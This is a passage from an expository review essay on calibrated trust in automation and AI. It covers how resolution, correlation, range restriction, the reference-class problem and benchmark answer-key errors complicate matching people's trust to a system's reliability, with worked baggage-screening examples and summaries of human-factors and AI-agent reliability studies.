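Lee and See's "resolution" differs slightly from Murphy's. Suppose a screener rates the four aids at 75.1%, 75.2%, 75.3% and 75.4%. By Murphy's measure the resolution is perfect, because the figures sort the aids perfectly and the measure ignores their values. The correlation is also 1. Lee and See would call the resolution poor, because the screener's trust hardly changes between a bad aid and a good one. To find out whether people's expectations change enough when reliability changes, a researcher has to look at sensitivity.

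Siegert derives Murphy's terms by comparing three scores: the forecaster's own, the score after correction, and the score of someone who always states the overall average. Calibration error is how much correction would improve the forecaster's score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant one. This comparison also works for scores that don't square the errors. Foster and Hart's 2026 paper proves that the split into calibration and sorting holds for every *proper* scoring rule, meaning any rule under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability.

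### Calibration without knowledge

Statisticians argued against using calibration as a test of knowledge long before anyone applied the argument to automation. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg called such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency.

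Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. A third, who says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones, is not calibrated but has a lower Brier score than the constant forecaster (1/16 against 1/4). This is Cleo's case with a smaller error, so here the uncalibrated forecaster is also more accurate. The paper also cites Foster and Vohra's 1998 result that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, without using any knowledge of weather. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

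Asking people whether they are calibrated doesn't help establish whether they are. Dawid proved that a forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Even a terrible record would not change that. Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory, since no realistic forecaster would be so sure.

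A defender of the match can reply that all this is beside the point, because nobody in human factors would call Ben calibrated. Dawid's paper suggests how the two senses are related. Instead of grouping days by the forecast alone, a tester can pick out any set of days using information available in advance, and compare the average forecast with the frequency of rain on those days. If rain tends to follow rain, the constant forecaster passes the test on all days together but fails it on days after rain. Ben likewise passes on all the aids' verdicts together but fails on those of Aid 1, where he expects 75% and gets 60%. To be calibrated on each aid separately, he would have to match each aid's reliability. The two views therefore differ over which outputs a test of calibration should keep apart. (Ana might fail too, if the tester separated tightly packed bags from the rest.)

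Calibrated people might still *tend* to know more, which the algebra doesn't settle, since experience with a system could plausibly teach a person both its average reliability and when it does better or worse. But in practice, good calibration can occur with weak correlation. In *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification*, witnesses were fairly well calibrated, but their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Most had answered with medium confidence, much as Ben does.

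AI models' confidence scores show a similar pattern. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite several studies that found only a weak correlation between how well these scores are calibrated and how well they discriminate between right and wrong answers. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones. These results concern single answers, and a user's expectation of a whole system could behave differently, but they give little reason to assume that good calibration comes with good discrimination.

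### Why a narrow range lowers a correlation

A correlation depends on the systems as well as on the person who judges them. Suppose an airport only buys aids that pass a demanding test, and has four that are right 88%, 89%, 90% and 91% of the time. Dev again judges them by manufacturer, giving 89% to the first and third and 90% to the others. He is calibrated and within one point of the truth on every aid. His correlation is 0.45, exactly what it was when he was off by 10 points on every aid, because his errors and the differences between the aids have shrunk by the same factor.

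Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. Widening the range has the opposite effect. If we add a plainly broken fifth aid to the original four, one that is right only 10% of the time and that Dev correctly puts at 10%, his correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.95, though he has learned nothing about the other four.

The correlation between trust and reliability depends partly on the range of reliabilities that experimenters choose to present. Trust will appear to track reliability better in a study of aids that range from 60% to 90% reliable than it would among the similar products a buyer might be comparing. Among similar products, the correlation can be low even when people estimate each one's reliability very accurately, and noise in the reliability figures lowers it further. Reporting the mean squared error and the spread of the reliabilities alongside the correlation would let readers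 distinguish these cases.

In eyewitness research, *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative* notes that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can vary dramatically even when the two are perfectly calibrated, because it depends on how the answers are spread over the levels of confidence. For example, if perfectly calibrated witnesses give half their answers with 60% confidence and half with 80%, the correlation is 0.22. If the two levels are 50% and 90%, it is 0.44.

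Misreading low correlations may have had practical consequences. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that an eyewitness's confidence is usually a highly reliable indicator of accuracy when the police use proper identification procedures, but that the legal system has increasingly taken the research to show no meaningful relationship between the two.

### Across systems, across people and over time

Ana's expectations are perfect, and their correlation with reliability across the four aids is 1. Their correlation with individual verdicts, each counted as right or wrong, is only 0.26. The second figure is lower because it measures how well her expectations predict single verdicts, and knowing an aid's average reliability isn't enough to predict those well. Her judgment of the aids is the same in both cases, so a researcher who reported 0.26 as a measure of how well she knows them would badly mislead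 readers.

A correlation *across systems*, calculated for one person, is the natural measure of whether that person can tell good systems from bad. Many experiments can't provide it because each participant uses only one aid. They can only show, *across people*, whether participants with better aids expect more of them. The two correlations can even have opposite signs. Suppose a screener at one airport uses Aids 1 and 2, which are right 60% and 70% of the time, and expects them to be right 85% and 95% of the time. A more pessimistic screener at another airport uses Aids 3 and 4, which are right 80% and 90% of the time, and expects 55% and 65%. Each screener's expectations have a correlation of 1 with the aids' reliability, but the correlation across all four aids is −0.71 because the more optimistic screener happens to have the worse aids.

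Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), in *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence*, tested whether a given witness's more confident answers were more often right. Earlier studies had compared confident witnesses with unconfident ones and found almost no relation between confidence and accuracy. In the new study, 96 people answered questions about a crime they had witnessed and rated their confidence in each answer. The correlations within and between witnesses were similarly low, with an average of 0.14 between witnesses, but researchers had to measure both to find this out.

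Pooled estimates can also be calibrated even when each participant's estimate is wrong. If one participant expects 70% accuracy from an aid that is right 60% of the time, and another expects 70% from an aid that is right 80% of the time, their average expectation matches the aids' average accuracy, but each is off by 10 percentage points. An experiment with one aid per participant can show that people's errors cancel out, but not that any one of them would be calibrated across several aids.

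*Over time*, correlation concerns whether a person's expectation rises and falls with a system's reliability, as in Pop and colleagues' experiment, where the luggage aid's reliability changed during the session. This correlation is sensitive to delay. Suppose a screener always expects the aid to perform as it did last month. If the aid declines steadily by 5 points a month, the screener's correlation is 1, and the delay shows up only as a constant overestimate of 5 points. If the aid alternates between 90% and 80%, the same habit produces a correlation of −1 and a bias of zero over any even number of months.

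## The view that trust is more than a reliability estimate

Two screeners may both correctly estimate that the luggage aid is right about 85 times in 100 and still trust it to different degrees. One is new to the job and glad of the help, while the other has found knives unaided for twenty years and would take the blame for a missed one. Lee and See's definition of trust allows for this difference because it refers to the person's goals and vulnerability as well as to the system. They also counted how well a system performs, how it works and what its designers meant it to do as grounds for trust.

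On this view, a belief about reliability is only one cause of trust, so a person could know an aid's reliability exactly and still give trust ratings that hardly follow it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) sorts the causes into the three types used in Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review. *Dispositional* trust is a lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind. *Situational* trust depends on the task, the risks and the person's own state, including self-confidence. *Learned* trust comes from experience with the particular system, and the system's reliability should affect this type most.

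### How one recommendation changes trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changed from one recommendation to the next. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later tried to recognize some of them. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose between two pictures, saw which one an automated aid recommended, and made a final choice. The participant then learned whether that choice was right and, since there were only two pictures, could tell whether the aid had been right too. After this, the participant marked their trust in the aid on a line scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

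Reliability mattered a good deal. After the 40th trial, trust averaged 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 in the three groups, and each extra percentage point of reliability went with 1.32 extra points of trust. But participants had also filled in a questionnaire beforehand about their propensity to trust machines, and each extra point on it went with another 0.45 points of trust. Someone who scored 20 points higher on the questionnaire would therefore trust the same aid about 9 points more, as if it were 7 percentage points more reliable. People also differed widely for other reasons. Among those with the 70% aid, the standard deviation of final trust was 25.7 points, slightly more than the gap between the average ratings of the 70% and 90% aids.

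The changes from one trial to the next depended on more than whether the aid was right:

| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

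Failures lowered trust by more than successes raised it, a pattern researchers call negativity bias. A person who only kept a tally of the aid's successes and failures would show the same pattern. Someone who has seen the aid succeed 15 times in 20 would estimate its reliability at 75%. One more success would raise that estimate by 1.2 points, to 76.2%, while one more failure would lower it by 3.6 points, to 71.4%. Participants reported almost exactly these changes in trust when their own answers were right throughout.

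A tally can't explain the other differences. Trust rose more when the aid corrected a participant's mistake (1.9 points) than when it confirmed a right answer (1.2). It fell more when the aid's bad advice led a participant to abandon a right answer (5.0) than when the participant ignored the advice (3.7). Yang and colleagues regard both effects as biases, and they are if trust ought to equal reliability. If trust is about getting help, the first effect looks sensible, because correcting a mistake helps more than confirming a right answer. The second is harder to defend, because the aid's error was the same whether or not anyone acted on it. It may also have arisen because participants chose when to follow the aid, and they may have followed its bad advice when their trust was already high and had further to fall.

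### Disposition, self-confidence and the stakes

Some people's trust hardly responds to a system's record at all. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, asked 130 people to look for threats in drone images with the help of a detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. The researchers then fitted a simple learning model to each person's ratings:

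predicted trust = (*a* + *w*<sub>s</sub>*S*) / (*a* + *w*<sub>s</sub>*S* + *b* + *w*<sub>f</sub>*F*)

*S* and *F* are the numbers of the detector's successes and failures so far, *a* and *b* are the person's initial good and bad expectations, and the two weights *w* set how much each new success or failure counts. With equal weights, the model combines a simple count of successes and failures with those initial expectations.

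The ratings of 91 participants fitted this pattern fairly well, with average weights of 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure. Another 25, whom Chung and Yang call disbelievers, reported very low trust throughout. Their average weights were 0.43 for a success and 6.48 for a failure, so a failure counted about 15 times as much. The trust of the remaining 14 fluctuated in ways the model couldn't predict. The mix of types didn't differ detectably between reliability levels, but those levels spanned only 8 percentage points, which left little chance for a difference to appear.

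The disbelievers had expected less of automation before they started, which suggests that disposition played a part. Afterwards they also reported more confidence in their own performance (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the largest group). They checked the images themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51%, but detected threats no better, and did worse on a second task that they had to leave to check the images. Their confidence may have made them distrust the detector, or checking so often may have made them confident. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, found that in a colour-judgment task an aid's reliability had more influence on trust when people's self-confidence rose, so self-confidence doesn't simply lower trust.

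The effect of the stakes is harder to isolate. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated automated car. On a sunny drive, the drivers rated their trust at 5.72 out of 7 and took over the controls 1.3 times on average. On a riskier drive, the rating fell to 3.77, takeovers rose to 3.3, and drivers spent less of their time watching videos. But the riskier drive combined heavy rain and a threat to cut participants' pay with four slight swerves towards the lane marking. A driver who sees the car swerve has reason to think it less reliable, whatever is at stake, so an experiment that changed only the money would be a better test.

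Trust also seems to depend on how well people can predict or explain what a system does. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, participants trusted a predictable software agent more than an equally reliable but less predictable one, but only when both were highly reliable. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 railway signallers who had each worked for at least five years with a system that sets routes for trains. The signallers who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, and understanding was the strongest of the aspects of trust that the questionnaire covered. Reliability may still have mattered, but it could explain few of the differences between the signallers because they all used the same well-established system.

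### When behaviour follows reliability and trust does not

If trust has so many causes, it might stay level while reliability changes, as Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Their participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which were always split 51 to 49. They gave a first answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer, without learning which colour was correct. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials for 40 people, and fell from 100% to 50% for another 40. Every ten trials, participants marked how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

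Trust didn't differ detectably between the groups, either overall or in how it changed from block to block. Holland and colleagues defined dependence as how often participants switched their answer when the aid disagreed with their first one. Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 3 points in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

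Participants may have known how good the aid was even though their ratings did not reflect it. They had some evidence, since a better aid agrees more often with anyone who does better than chance. If a participant's first answers are right 70% of the time, an aid that is 50% reliable will agree with half of them and a perfect aid with 70%. A participant who noticed how often the aid agreed could have formed a fair idea of its reliability and acted on it.

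But dependence could have followed reliability without anyone changing their mind about the aid. Suppose this participant is usually less sure of her wrong answers than of her right ones. When the aid disagrees, she switches 60% of the time if her first answer was wrong and 40% of the time if it was right. With the 50% aid, she was right in 70% of the disagreements, so she switches in 46% of them. With a perfect aid, she was wrong in every disagreement, so she switches in 60%. Her dependence has risen by 14 points, about as much as it changed in the experiment, though she has learned nothing about the aid. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants couldn't judge their own performance, which would weaken this explanation. But they asked about self-confidence only every ten trials, so their data don't show how sure participants were of each answer. They also didn't ask anyone to estimate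 the aid's reliability as a percentage. The experiment shows that trust ratings and behaviour can diverge, but not that accurate beliefs about the aid's reliability produced the behaviour.

Lack of feedback doesn't fully explain why trust stayed level. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the correct answer after every trial of a similar task, and trust still didn't follow the changes in reliability. The group that started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout. Yet trust ratings can reflect reliability, as Yang and colleagues' three groups show. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, the same people rated a model that was right 90% of the time as more trustworthy than one that was right 60% of the time. Perhaps ratings reflect steady reliability better than gradual changes in it.

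Trust sometimes follows reliability more closely than behaviour does. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that varied reliability and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence as reliability increased, the reverse of Holland and colleagues' result. Across people, trust ratings and dependence are only weakly correlated. Patton's dissertation reports an average correlation of 0.15, with individual results from −0.23 to 0.71. Squaring the average gives about 0.02, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in how much people depend on automation.

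### Asking for a percentage

Someone who thinks calibrated trust should match reliability can attribute these findings to the trust ratings, which mix a belief about the system with mood, temperament and the consequences of a mistake. As with the problem of scales, the remedy is to ask people for a percentage, as Hutchinson and colleagues did when they compared such estimates with people's acceptance of advice.

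*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers some support for this view. In one experiment, participants' estimates of how often human advisers erred correlated with the advisers' records, but their ratings of the advisers' reliability and their willingness to follow the advice did not. Measuring only ratings or behaviour would have missed what these participants had noticed. Another experiment points the other way. Without feedback, people who talked with an unhelpful AI assistant rated it as less persuasive and more deceptive than a helpful one, but their estimates of how often it erred didn't reflect the difference until feedback confirmed the errors.

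Even a good estimate of reliability may not guide what people do. In the same series of experiments, participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant's advice rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed it on 61% of the final trials. Habit, deference, or the effort of working out an answer alone might explain this. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little faith in AI's accuracy but used it because it was available in the middle of the night and spared them the embarrassment of asking a person. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 army aviators in a simulator for *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, and found that neither trust ratings nor the automation's reliability (70% or 90%) predicted how much the aviators used it. The aviators handed over some kinds of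 task more than others, and accepted more of the system's offers of help when their workload was high. With so few aviators, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust.

A study that reports how well people track reliability therefore has to state whether it correlated reliability with their estimates, their trust ratings or their behaviour. Holland and colleagues' participants did not detectably track reliability in their ratings and tracked it somewhat in their behaviour, but whether their estimates tracked it is unknown. The study also has to measure reliability itself, which *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* did not. In that survey of 342 AI users, trust was associated with the perceived accuracy of the system (a coefficient of 0.49), and reliance with users' perception of how well calibrated their trust was (0.60), so both results relate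 one opinion to another.

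## The view that reliability is not one known number

An aid's reliability depends on the cases over which someone measures it. Suppose the luggage aid is right on 95% of clear images and 60% of cluttered ones, and 80% of an airport's images are clear. Its overall reliability is:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%

A screener who sees the ordinary mix of bags and expects the aid to be 88% reliable is correct. Her colleague handles only cluttered bags and also expects 88%, perhaps because the manufacturer's brochure gives that figure. The figure is accurate for the ordinary mix, but the colleague overestimates the aid's reliability on cluttered bags by 28 points.

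The choice of cases can even change which aid is better. A second aid is right on 85% of images of either kind.

| | Clear images | Cluttered images | Ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aid | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Second aid | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The first aid is better when more than about 71% of the images are clear. If the colleague has learned from experience to expect 60% from the first aid and 85% from the second, her expectations are exactly right for cluttered bags. But a researcher who compared them with the overall figures would find a correlation of −1 and conclude that she was wrong about which aid was more reliable.

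On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a person's expectation matches an aid's reliability until someone has specified the tasks, the conditions, the period and what counts as correct. People who define calibrated trust as this match can accept the point and limit their claims to particular conditions, such as cluttered images. But they then need a way to choose the cases and enough data on them.

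### Which cases count

Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. It has a counterpart in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, where reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a process that reliably leads to true beliefs produced it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that this theory is incomplete until it says which process it means. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, whereas reliability belongs to types of process that can happen again. Her belief came from many types at once:

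- forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable
- judging a tree to be a maple from a distinctively maple-like appearance, which is much more reliable
- identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a windowpane

Conee and Feldman ask for a principled rule that picks out the right type in every case. They look for one in common sense, in science and in the context of the judgment, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".

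A screener's problem is easier in one respect, because she needs only a class of cases that suits her decision, not a rule that settles when beliefs are justified. If she is deciding whether to open cluttered bags that the aid has cleared, the aid's record on uncluttered images is irrelevant. But a cluttered bag may also contain a laptop and have come through an old scanner, and the aid may have a different record on each of these classes. If she narrowed the class to bags exactly like this one, there would be no record to consult.

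Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 90% as a Scout and 67% as a Canadian, and there is nobody else like him to check. (The totals happen to imply that Alfred paid, since otherwise there would be 11 payers, but the difficulty doesn't depend on these numbers.)

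They argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once. Suppose two statistical models each estimate the probability that the aid will be right about each bag. Both models are correct on average for cluttered bags and for bags from old scanners, but they disagree about many individual bags. An analyst can collect the bags where the first model's estimate is at least 10 percentage points higher than the second's. The models' average estimates for those bags also differ by at least 10 points, so the aid's actual success rate on them can't equal both. If there are enough such bags, the analyst can see which model is further off, correct it and look for the next disagreement.

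This builds on *multicalibration*, the requirement that a model's predictions be right on average within each of many overlapping classes. After enough corrections, two models can't differ substantially over a large share of cases, though they may still differ over any particular bag. The procedure also needs many cases and a record of the right answers, so an airport can't use it if it never finds out what was in the bags it let through.

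### Which period, and what counts as correct

Reliability also depends on the period measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a "temporality problem" that Frise raised in 2018. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so the reliability of believing a forecast depends on whether we count only today's forecasts, all forecasts so far or those of the last few years. Software updates create the same problem over much shorter periods. If an aid is right 80% of the time from January to November and an update raises this to 92% for December, its reliability for the year is 81%, assuming the same number of bags each month. A screener who expects 92% in December is right by that month's figure but 11 points too high by the annual one.

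Some philosophers would measure reliability only under normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they still need to explain what "normal" means. An airport, for instance, would have to decide whether the summer holidays are normal.

Even with the cases and period fixed, someone has to decide which outputs are correct. Answer keys contain mistakes, sometimes many. The benchmark τ-bench uses simulated customer service to test AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Other researchers checked its 50 airline tasks and found errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, in 24. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 sound ones. On the sound tasks, accuracy was considerably higher and the agents' stated confidence was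 better calibrated. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

Errors in an answer key can also make a person's well-calibrated trust look like overtrust. Suppose a baggage-screening aid is right about 90% of bags, and the answer key used to test it is wrong about a random 10%. The aid and the key agree when both are right (81% of bags) or both are wrong (1%), so the aid's measured reliability is 82%. A screener who correctly expects 90% appears to overtrust the aid by 8 percentage points.

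Even with a correct answer key, people can disagree about whether a right answer is enough to count as a success. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person. Someone who counts only correct answers would score both cases the other way.

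### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will perform its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents don't yet fit this definition. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody anticipated, so there is no fixed set of demands for calculating a failure rate. The software and data around it also keep changing.

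They therefore use "reliability" more broadly than the share of outputs that are correct, and divide it into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency* is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats the same task under the same conditions.
- *Robustness* is how well its accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user words the request differently.
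- *Predictability* is how well its stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed.
- *Safety* is how rarely it breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorized refunds, and how little harm results when it does.

One measure of consistency, called outcome consistency, uses the agent's success rate on each task, *p*<sub>t</sub>, over repeated attempts. For *T* tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × sum over all tasks of (2*p*<sub>t</sub> − 1)²

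A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time contributes 0. Imagine two agents that are both right 60% of the time. The first always succeeds at the same six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four, so its outcome consistency is 1. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task, and its outcome consistency is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. (With only a few attempts per task, chance would raise the second figure.)

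Someone who gives the second agent the same task every day can rightly expect it to succeed 60% of the time. The first agent will either succeed at that task every day or fail every day, so 60% is the wrong expectation. A consistent agent is easier to learn about, but its overall average is a worse guide to any one task. Consistency alone doesn't make an agent good, since an agent that failed at everything would also score 1 for consistency.

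Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web and working with files. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

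Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but some did much worse when a request was reworded. Recent models broke fewer rules and their confidence was better calibrated, but on GAIA it was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

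Calibration varied with the tasks, so a summary of an agent's calibration has to name the benchmark. The agents' confidence was much closer to their actual success rates on GAIA than on τ-bench, where all of them were severely overconfident and only the newer Claude models had improved somewhat.

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. The researchers say other weights may suit other uses; a brainstorming tool, for example, shouldn't give the same ideas every time. They answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway by saying that this is true of a perfect agent, but today's agents are imperfect, and two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

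### One answer or every answer

A single success rate also depends on what counts as success. Google researchers built a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

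Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The lower figure doesn't mean the higher one was wrong. The 97% figure is the relevant one for someone who asks one question and checks the answer. A company that wants to leave the model unattended on a task needs to know, more than that, the chance of getting through a whole series without an error. A user who expects 97% could be well calibrated in the first case and more than 10 points too optimistic in the second.

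Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the questions are not a random sample of easy ones, so the results don't show how often the models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who never gives a model pictures should expect a different error rate from one who often does.

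### Tests and use

Testing an aid on more images reduces random error, but it doesn't show how the aid performs on a different mix of images. For the aid that is right on 88% of the ordinary mix, a typical random error is about 3 percentage points in a test of 100 images and 0.3 points in a test of 10,000. The colleague who sees only cluttered bags would still overestimate the aid's accuracy by 28 points if she relied on the larger test, because that test also uses the ordinary mix.

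The test would help her if the manufacturer reported results for clear and cluttered images separately. An airport where half the bags are cluttered could then calculate an expected reliability of 77.5%. This assumes that the aid does as well on each kind of image at the airport as in the test, which may not hold if the airport has a different scanner or smugglers start using a new kind of knife.

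This correction is especially important because tests often use a much higher share of bags with weapons than a real checkpoint would see. Otherwise, testers would need an enormous number of bags to include enough weapons. Suppose an aid flags 80% of bags with weapons and clears 95% of harmless ones. Suppose also that half the bags in the test contain a weapon, compared with one in 1,000 at the checkpoint.

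| | Test | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bags with a weapon | 50% | 0.1% |
| Reliability over all bags | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| Share of flagged bags that contain a weapon | 94% | 1.6% |

The aid is more reliable at the checkpoint than in the test because it judges harmless bags more accurately than bags with weapons, and nearly all the bags at the checkpoint are harmless. Yet its alarms there are almost always false. A screener who searches only flagged bags might come to think that the aid is nearly useless, while one who reads the test report might expect nearly every alarm to be real. Both are relying on accurate counts, and the aid's ability to tell weapons from harmless objects is the same in both places.

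The reliability of AI agents is also hard to measure because their surroundings change after the test. Rabanser and colleagues note that a typical benchmark runs an agent once in a fixed environment, whereas in use, databases change and tools are updated. They recommend varying the test environment systematically and retesting regularly. They also acknowledge that their own format changes covered only some of the variation agents meet in practice, and that they tried only one way of connecting each model to its tools on each benchmark.

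Pan and colleagues apply the methods of reliability engineering to the same problem. They say a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" (the users, inputs, tools and conditions it covers) and evidence. The evidence may stop being valid if someone changes the model, the data it draws on or its tools. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician follows. No single component appears to have failed, so testing each one separately could miss the problem. Many more test runs would also miss it if they used last year's documents.

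Someone who watches a system operate might notice such a change before the testers do, though people vary in how well they detect falling reliability. Until the testers notice it too, her expectation could be closer to the truth than the official figure, and researchers who used the official figure would count the difference as her error.

### Decisions without a right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions have no right answer, unlike the cases discussed so far. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. But that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about the distance, so trusting it on that point was warranted, but it is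 hard to say whether following its advice was a good decision.

They borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a *small world*, the decision-maker can list the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences, even if some of the probabilities are unknown. In a *large world*, parts of that list are missing and nobody can fill them in. Their argument is that calibration makes sense only in small worlds, for three reasons:

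1. Calibration compares how trustworthy a system seems with how trustworthy it is, so there must be some way to judge whether its outputs are correct. A map settles which path is shorter. Nothing comparable settles in advance which path will avoid an injury.
2. The standard of comparison must stay the same while the person uses the system. But people often form their preferences as they decide, and the system's advice may change what they want.
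3. The decision itself must be fixed, with known goals and options. The hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. A study that asks only whether the hiker was right to trust the recommendation leaves these options out.

They conclude from this that researchers have applied an idea from industrial automation to medicine, policing and investment without checking whether its assumptions still hold. They say that in many experiments, researchers make the idea fit by turning an open-ended problem into a well-defined one with known correct answers.

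The first and third reasons limit what calibration can achieve more than they undermine the idea. The hiker can be perfectly calibrated about the tool's distance measurements and still choose badly, because distance was only part of the problem. A researcher can therefore study the hiker's expectations about distance, as long as he doesn't present the result as a study of good decisions. The second reason is a more serious challenge to the idea. Suppose someone takes up a career that an AI adviser recommended, and over the years comes to value what that career offers. The advice was poor by her old preferences and good by her new ones, and more data on how her life went would not settle which preferences to judge it by.

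One reply is that researchers only need a better formal account of the decision. In 2024 Guo and colleagues proposed one, based on statistical decision theory, that compares people's reliance on AI with that of an ideally rational decision-maker. If researchers specify what each outcome is worth and how likely it is, they can determine how much someone should rely on the system. In 2025 Hullman and colleagues found that many experiments leave the decision underspecified, and argued that such studies can describe what people do but can't rigorously establish what they should have done.

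Benk and Sokol answer that this account assumes known values and an agreed best choice, which large-world decisions lack. They say it works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled". They agree with Hullman and colleagues that many experiments are underspecified, but object that requiring a full specification would exclude the decisions that matter most. They don't reject calibration for well-defined problems, and checking an X-ray image for a gun is close to one. Their disagreement with Guo and colleagues therefore depends largely on how many of the decisions people now bring to AI are well defined, and Benk and Sokol offer examples but no count.

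## What a correlation shows when reliability is itself an estimate

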